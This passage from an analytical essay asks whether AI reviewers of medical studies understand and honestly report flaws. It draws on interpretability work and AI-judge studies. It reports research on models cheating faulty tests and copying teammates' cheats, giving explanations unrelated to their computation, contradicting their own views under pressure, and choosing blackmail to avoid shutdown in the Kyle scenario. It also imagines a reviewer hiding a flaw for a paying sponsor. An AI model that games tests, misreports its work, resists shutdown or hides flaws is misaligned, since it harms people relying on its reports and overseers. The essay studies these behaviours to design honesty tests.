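The network solves this by doing the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, 12 and 14 would score only 0.44. A few wrong answers score high on that circle. For example, 30 would score 0.998 there, but it scores only 0.59 on the slow circle. When the network adds up the scores from all its circles, 13 has the highest total by a clear margin.

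Finding such a method depends on describing the numbers in the right way, as it did in Othello. Earlier researchers thought that networks that learn modular multiplication use a messier method for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent mess came from analysing multiplication with tools made for addition. The right tools showed that the network adds exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

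### Does the adding network understand?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit satisfies the main conditions of several philosophical accounts of understanding. The geometry it relies on is true. It brings thousands of separate sums under one principle, as Friedman and Kitcher require, and compresses them into one small procedure, as Wilkenfeld's account requires. It gets unseen sums right, which Beckmann and Queloz count as the inferential ability that Hills and Grimm require. They also think it contains the explanatory connections that matter to Strevens and Khalifa.

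They are right about compression. The network also meets Freeborn's four conditions, as long as what it is supposed to understand is only addition modulo 113.

The claim is much weaker on the ability account. The network takes in two numbers and outputs a third. It can't follow an explanation, give one or supply the reason for a conclusion, so it lacks most of the six abilities on Hills's list. Khalifa requires a reliable ability to reject bad explanations, and the network is never given an explanation.

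Even on the dependence account, the network's understanding is incomplete. Anyone who understands why 55 + 71 is 13 here can work out that it would be 12 with a modulus of 114. But this network learned to add with only one modulus, and its circuit represents how the answer depends on the two numbers but not how it depends on the modulus.

Beckmann and Queloz also seem to have no clear way to exclude a pocket calculator, which uses a compact and correct procedure and can do sums nobody has tried before. They could answer that the network found its own method, whereas engineers gave the calculator one. But someone could copy the network's weights into a new machine by hand, and the copy would do everything the original does without having found the method itself.

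The circuit is better evidence against the common argument that language models can only store answers or pick up surface patterns because they are trained only to predict the next item. This network stored answers at first and later learned a method for computing them. Other networks may learn different methods, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings led to different circuits. So a journal can't assume that two reviewers with the same perfect score work in the same way.

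The circuit is fixed once training ends, and Beckmann and Queloz also write that it is usually harder for language models than for people to discover a new principle while working on a problem. But AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which makes this hard to defend as a general limit of language models.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Larger models use some of the same geometry. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The helix records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining rotations, much as the small network does.

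Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit exactly. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the first route put the sum near 92 and the second required it to end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When someone asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

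This is a clear failure of basing, because the stated method didn't produce the answer. It isn't a failure to understand addition, since both methods are correct and the model could presumably have used the schoolbook method if asked to show its work. The equivalent for a study reviewer would be a sound verdict accompanied by a sound critique that played no part in reaching it. The editor could send the critique to the vitamin D investigators without misleading them about their study, but it wouldn't help the editor predict how the reviewer will judge the pregnancy study.

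Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether it did the calculation it describes. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic's researchers found a representation of the step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. This second finding is less certain because, by Anthropic's own account, its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. The calculation could have taken place in the part that the researchers couldn't see.

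### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz think that a large model contains what they call a motley mix of mechanisms, including compact circuits like the one for modular addition, rough rules and memorised text. These run at the same time, and the output depends on their combined effect. The Othello model has such a mix too. Besides its representation of the board, it has parts that track how far the game has gone and favour squares near the edge in the later stages, because those are more often legal then.

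They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. They are therefore pessimistic about trusting a model even when it succeeds on a wide range of cases, because its success doesn't show whether the experts or the amateurs produced it. And even when researchers find an expert circuit, other mechanisms may override it.

For example, language models tend to reject valid but absurd arguments, such as the one about apples and institutions. Researchers who looked inside a model found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but the model still gave the wrong answer because other mechanisms, which respond to whether the content is plausible, outweighed that circuit.

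If an AI study reviewer wrongly flags the study in which a health service drew lots to decide who got the pills, it may have the same problem. If so, switching off the mechanism that responds to vitamins should correct the verdict. If that doesn't work, the reviewer probably lacks a circuit that detects when a treatment was assigned at random.

Researchers have also tried to separate the mechanisms in bulk. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo and colleagues, sorts a model's weights by how much the model's average error rises when someone changes them slightly. Suppose changing one set of weights adds 0.5 to the error on every input, while changing another adds 5 to the error on one input in a thousand. The average error rises by 0.5 in the first case but only 0.005 in the second. Sorting by this measure therefore separates weights used for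 many inputs from weights used for only a few.

When Merullo and colleagues removed the special-purpose weights, the model got much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. In one example, the intact model continued a long list of numbers with 018, 028 and 038, while an edited version kept the pattern but got the exact figures wrong, continuing with 019, 029 and 039.

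These results support the view that a model contains different kinds of mechanism, but they don't show which ones are good. The reviewer needs the fact that people who take supplements tend to smoke less, and special-purpose weights may hold this kind of isolated fact. The bad rule "flag observational studies" would affect its verdict on every medical paper. If the researchers tested the reviewer only on medical papers, that rule would look like a widely shared mechanism and would not be removed.

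Freeborn starts from a different point but reaches a similar view of neural networks, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. On this view, deep learning systems often understand something, because they have learned real patterns and can use them to predict. But their understanding falls short of the scientific ideal. Their internal variables often don't match the natural ones, they don't explicitly derive complicated facts from simpler ones, and their competence is spread over many fragments that each work locally, with little to unify them.

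In one common kind of network, such fragments can be flat pieces, many of them joined at their edges to form the surface that is the network's output. Training adjusts the pieces until the surface fits the data. With enough pieces, the surface can interpolate very closely between known cases, but its outermost pieces may slope in the wrong direction beyond those cases.

Freeborn describes how people see a model do something hard and think it must understand, then see it fail at something easy and think it can't. If understanding comes in fragments, as the hypothesis holds, we should expect both the success and the failure. The modular addition network is an exception, since it learned one method for all its sums, but Freeborn claims only that fragments are typical. He also leaves language models for separate treatment, so applying the hypothesis to a study reviewer is a guess.

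### Whether a mixture deserves less trust

People use shortcuts too. An experienced referee may sense that a paper is weak before working out why, but we don't conclude that referees understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but think people have a distinctive ability to notice a poor shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They believe people earn more trust because of this ability.

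That contrast is less sharp than it used to be. Models that reason at length before answering can also revise a first impression, and GPT-5.4 caught many more of the hard-to-spot bad citations in legal briefs when it had time to reason. People often fail to override their shortcuts, as when reviewers missed most of the errors planted in trial reports.

A mixture of mechanisms can also be more reliable than any one of them. When Claude adds two numbers, one route roughly estimates the sum and another finds its last digit. Neither gives the exact sum alone, but together they do whenever the estimate is within four of it, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Even the modular addition circuit, which Beckmann and Queloz admire for its economy, needs several imprecise circles to get a precise answer.

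Combining a reviewer's rough rules helps only if they fail on different studies, as with a panel of reviewers. If all the rules go wrong on studies of drugs in pregnancy, combining them won't help with those studies. So an editor shouldn't trust a reviewer less just because it has many mechanisms, but should want to know which one prevails when they disagree.

Behaviour can partly answer that question, so Beckmann and Queloz overstate how much a model's success conceals. In the 20 studies where the label gives the wrong answer, the label conflicts with the flaw, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. Evidence from inside the model would add most where the examiner can't construct such a conflict because nobody knows what the competing mechanism is.

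### Looking inside AI judges

Most interpretability research concerns tasks such as arithmetic and recalling facts, but some researchers turned to AI judges in 2026. *Beyond Scores* (2026) asks almost exactly the editor's question, whether a judge identifies the specific defect or just gives a rating that fits patterns in its training data. It studies how summaries of articles are rated by two models trained to judge computer-generated text. The researchers could damage one part of a summary and follow the effect through the model.

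They found that information moved through both judges in a structured and coherent way, and they reject the idea that the judges simply matched surface features to ratings. This is encouraging because rating a summary is a real task of criticism. But the judge can compare the summary with the original article, whereas a study reviewer has no record of what happened to the 40,000 people who might or might not have taken vitamin D. An orderly flow of information also doesn't rule out that a judge is following a cue.

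An AI judge's stated verdict can differ from the preference represented inside it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) ranked 50 AI judges on eight sets of test questions, first by their stated verdicts and then by preferences that the researchers read from the judges' internal states. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean they were identical, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.74. The top judge differed between the two rankings on seven of the eight sets.

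One explanation is that some judges represent which answer is better but don't fully use this when they give a verdict, like the imaginary person whose brain encodes the law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Another explanation is that part of the skill belongs to the researchers' method of reading the judge. Researchers could help decide between the two by changing the internal preference, since if the verdict also changes, the judge was using that preference.

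*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies that approach to bias. It looks for a direction in a judge's activations along which scoring bias concentrates, and aims both to manipulate the bias and to detect it. Even if nobody could correct the judge, a journal could send a manuscript to a human referee whenever the detector flagged bias.

An editor might also watch a model's internal representation of something as familiar. Anthropic researchers found a circuit that makes Claude decline to answer by default, unless this representation switches it off. When they activated the representation artificially, Claude claimed that an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error happens naturally when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. For the same reason, a reviewer that recognised the drug in the pregnancy study might give a verdict too readily, when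 it should have replied that nobody can tell from these data.

### From the Othello board to the pregnancy study

The Othello model was easier to examine than the study reviewer would be. The game has only 64 squares, each in one of three states. A short program can work out the board after any list of moves, so Nanda and colleagues could train their probes on 3.5 million correctly labeled games. Nobody has 3.5 million medical studies correctly labeled for confounding, and experts would disagree about some of the labels. The Othello results show that training on text-like sequences can produce an accurate internal model that guides the output, but they don't show that any particular reviewer has such a model of medicine.

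The length of the text is another obstacle. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. A medical paper contains thousands of words, and the reviewer may write thousands more before it reaches a verdict. The company expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, for texts of that length. If the journal used an AI system to interpret the reviewer, it would also have to check whether that system was right.

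An examiner doesn't need to understand the whole reviewer, however. The Othello method could answer a narrower question about the vitamin D study, whether a representation of confounding produces the verdict. The examiner would train a probe on studies in which the observational label doesn't reliably indicate confounding, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the label. The examiner would then weaken the direction the probe found while the reviewer read the original study, and strengthen it while the reviewer read the version with the lottery. If the verdict on the original changed from "flag" to "pass", the verdict on the lottery version changed from "pass" to "flag", and similar changes in other directions had no effect, the examiner would have good evidence that the reviewer was basing its verdicts on confounding.

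That evidence would apply to the pregnancy study better than a score would, because the examiner could check whether the same representation was active when the reviewer read that study. Strong activation would suggest that the reviewer was treating the study as confounded, as it had treated the vitamin D study, though the reviewer could still be wrong about this one.

Approvals remain harder to check. If the probe finds no sign of confounding in the pregnancy study, the reviewer may have ruled it out, missed it or represented it in a form that the probe can't detect, as when the first linear probes failed to find the Othello board. The study may also have a different flaw, and nobody can train a probe for a flaw that no expert has thought of.

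## Understanding and honesty

A probe for confounding can show, at best, that the reviewer sees the flaw in a study, but not that the reviewer will report it. For example, the maker of the pregnancy drug might also pay for the journal's reviewing service, and the reviewer's instructions might mention this. The reviewer could then work out that doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier women, which makes the drug look safer than it is, and still approve the study without mentioning the problem.

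To the editor, deliberately hiding a flaw looks the same as honestly missing it, and may even look better. If approvals come with a list of the explanations the reviewer ruled out, a reviewer that knows where the flaw is also knows which explanation to leave out. So greater understanding can make a dishonest critique harder to catch.

Understanding can't make up for dishonesty. A reviewer that detects 95% of fatal flaws and reports 80% of those it detects will report 76% of all fatal flaws to the journal. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 80%.

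### Relying and trusting

The philosopher Annette Baier used the possibility of betrayal to separate trust from mere reliance. You can rely on an alarm clock, but it hasn't betrayed you if it breaks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, most philosophers now agree that trust is reliance plus something else, and that a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. When we take someone's word, the willingness that matters most is sincerity, which means saying what they believe.

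Philosophers disagree about what motive a person must have for doing what we trust them to do. Russell Hardin thought it was enough that they want to keep the relationship going and so make our interests part of their own. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier required goodwill. Her critics reply that we trust strangers without assuming they have any towards us, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Others require moral integrity instead.

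Even an editor who doesn't care about betrayal has a reason to care about motives, because motives help predict what a source will do when nobody is checking. If a reviewer is honest only because its developer wants to keep customers, it has a reason to be honest about flaws those customers will eventually discover, but not about the pregnancy study.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to AI systems. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that people can rely on such systems but can't trust them, since they have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses the stronger view, held by some philosophers, that trust in an artefact is a category mistake. Talking only about reliance would avoid this dispute.

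By contrast, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) holds that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. This explains what is wrong with the reviewer that hides a flaw, without supposing that it has feelings about anyone. But it can be hard to decide what a system's function is. If the drug company had designed the reviewer to get the company's studies published, the reviewer's function would be to approve them.

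Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can place in objects as well as in other people. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. Busy editors probably treat a reviewing service the same way, but such trust is unwise for the pregnancy study. The climber can stop asking because people have tested similar ropes under heavier loads than hers.

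The sceptics may be right about the word "trust", but the editor still needs something like sincerity from the reviewer. Unlike a rope, an AI system can give a false report of how reliable it is. It can do this even if it has no beliefs in the full sense, because what it tells the editor can differ from what it represents internally or from what it would say in other circumstances.

### The same knowledge, different answers

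Researchers can test for this difference without settling whether models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by recording what a model gives as its own view and then pressuring it to say something else. A model that is merely ignorant scores low on accuracy, while one that contradicts its own view scores low on honesty. The benchmark has over 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In some, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in others it has to decide whether to stand by its own falsehood.

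Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that accuracy can improve without honesty improving.

In a preliminary experiment reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it could answer. It got all 129 two-option questions right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Weakening a single internal feature connected with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

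A score of 48.1% is not enough to call this lying. It is about what guessing would give, and a model that always chose the wrong option on purpose would score close to zero. The researchers found that the refusal feature stopped parts of the model from attending to the correct answer. But the difference between lying and failing to attend to the correct answer would matter little to an editor who received the wrong one.

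### A cheat that spreads

Colleagues can also change how a model behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to get past a test, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

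Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This doesn't yet show that conduct changed while competence stayed the same, because an agent that sees a teammate's cheat also learns how to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. So Vaid planted the same cheat in the file and changed only the file's comments on it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author lowered the share of agents who cheated from 96% to 68%. The agents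 saw the same code either way, so know-how can't explain the drop.

Another experiment resembles the case of the dishonest reviewer even more closely. Vaid had GPT-5.6 Luna review the agents' code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Other agents running on the same model then saw the cheats, nearly all marked "rejected", and cheated in 59 of 172 cases. The model therefore cheated about a third of the time when programming, even though it could recognise almost every cheat when reviewing code.

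Some agents may not have been sure that the test was wrong. Adding a note that it was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites an experiment by other researchers in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An editor therefore shouldn't assume that a developer's models are always honest because one was honest here.

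These agents wrote code and didn't judge anything, so applying the results to a panel of AI reviewers is a guess. But reviewers that share a file of past verdicts are in a similar position. Their equivalent of cheating might be approving a study without checking for confounding, after seeing that the journal had accepted such an approval. If three reviewers each did this independently 7% of the time, all three would do it for about one study in 2,900. If the second and third could see what the first had done and each copied it 94% of the time, all three would do it for about one study in 16.

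Each reviewer here might have found the flaw if it had worked alone, so this problem differs from the shared blind spots that make models miss the same flaws. Journals can easily avoid this problem by collecting every verdict before any reviewer sees another's.

Panels that do share their work need to hear objections early. When the file had no labels, 20% of Vaid's agents still cheated after a warning from an honest agent. When the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated. The AI reviewer's results also suggest that a journal should remove rejected work from the shared file, though Vaid didn't test whether this helps.

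### Teaching a model why

Perhaps a reviewer would report every flaw if it also understood why hiding one is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports relevant experiments at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

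Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then wrote new responses to the same kind of scenario. In these, the system not only resisted but also reasoned about its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

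Training the model to give advice worked best. In the training text, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model helps them think it through. The model is never tempted and never takes any action, yet its own misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell close to zero. This training needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on scenarios resembling the tests, and it also did better on a separate audit covering many kinds of misconduct. Training on the similar scenarios had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

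Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice taught the model ethical reasoning and not just right answers. If so, the model made an impressive transfer from what someone else should do to what it should do itself. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this, because the model resisted temptation in both sets of examples and the main difference was the reasoning. In another experiment, they kept the same users' questions but skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour was 19%, which also supports their explanation.

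But the rewriting may have changed more than the reasons, for example by making the advice more cautious or changing what it recommended. The examples with added reasoning also contained many declarations, such as statements of opposition to deception, which might teach a model to play an honest character without teaching it what is wrong with deceiving people. The original Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the reasons against sabotage don't depend on the saboteur's name. It would be useful to know whether the model trained on advice still had this weakness.

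More varied training data is a simpler explanation for some of the results. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training and made the instructions more varied. The tools were useless for the task and gave the model no new reasons to behave well, but its behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster. Variety could help explain why the advice carried over to the audit when the lookalikes didn't. It can't easily explain the effect of the rewriting, since the questions hadn't changed.

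A sensitivity test could help to separate these explanations. In one response, a model trained on advice rejected telling the company's leaders about the affair because it had no legitimate connection with the decision to shut the model down. An examiner could change the emails so that Kyle had taken a bribe to make that decision. A model that had learned the reason should then report him, while one that had only learned to leave private information alone would not.

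Even the good results may not extend very far. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, for another team at Anthropic, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments found the same thing about training on lookalikes, but Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had been using the new methods for some time. This later judgment should make an editor less confident that teaching reasons has solved the problem.

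Other recent results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits and on larger models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which training on traits such as truthfulness brought broad improvements. They succeeded with one open model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough for newer models. Good conduct can carry over to new situations, but nobody can yet predict how far.

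### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Models that chose blackmail in the Kyle scenario often discussed the ethics first. One wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail and called it an "ethical gray area", then went ahead because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could fully understand that such an act is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it.

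Motivational internalists think that people who sincerely judge an act to be wrong are thereby motivated, at least a little, not to do it. They could say that the blackmailing model never judged the act to be wrong, since it only called it a grey area, or that its goal outweighed a weak motive to refrain. Externalists think that moral judgment motivates people only if they also want to do what is right. Their usual example is the amoralist, who knows which acts are wrong and doesn't care. Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who understood the objection to a price rise but ignored it, seems to be an amoralist.

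R. M. Hare thought that when amoralists call something "wrong", they use the word in inverted commas and mean only that other people call it wrong. It is natural to suspect the same of a language model, which learned the word from other people's writing. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in their models, which even after training on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

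Depression is a harder case for internalists. Michael Stocker pointed out that people in despair can still see what would be good but have no desire to pursue it. Michael Smith therefore defended the weaker claim that people who judge an act right are either motivated to do it or practically irrational. His main evidence is that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. Externalists can explain this by saying that good people want to do whatever is right. Smith replies that this describes someone who cares about morality itself instead of the people it protects.

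On any of these views, a good explanation of why it is wrong to hide flaws isn't enough to show that the reviewer will be honest, so the editor doesn't need to decide which view is right. If externalists are right, the reviewer could give that explanation and not care. If internalists are right, it might be using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or its motive to be honest might be too weak to resist its instructions. On Smith's version of internalism, it might also lack that motive because it is irrational. An examiner therefore has to look at what the reviewer does when it has a reason to hide something.

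An examiner can test an AI reviewer's honesty by adapting the planted-hint test. The examiner gives the reviewer a flawed study and adds a note to its instructions saying that the journal's owner wants the study published. If the reviewer reliably reports the flaw without the note and omits it with the note, the problem is not a lack of understanding. The reviewer's written reasoning may not reveal the omission, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The examiner should also vary the pressure and keep the notes secret. If the developer trains the reviewer on hundreds of notes from journal owners, it may learn to resist those notes and still give in to pressure from a drug company.
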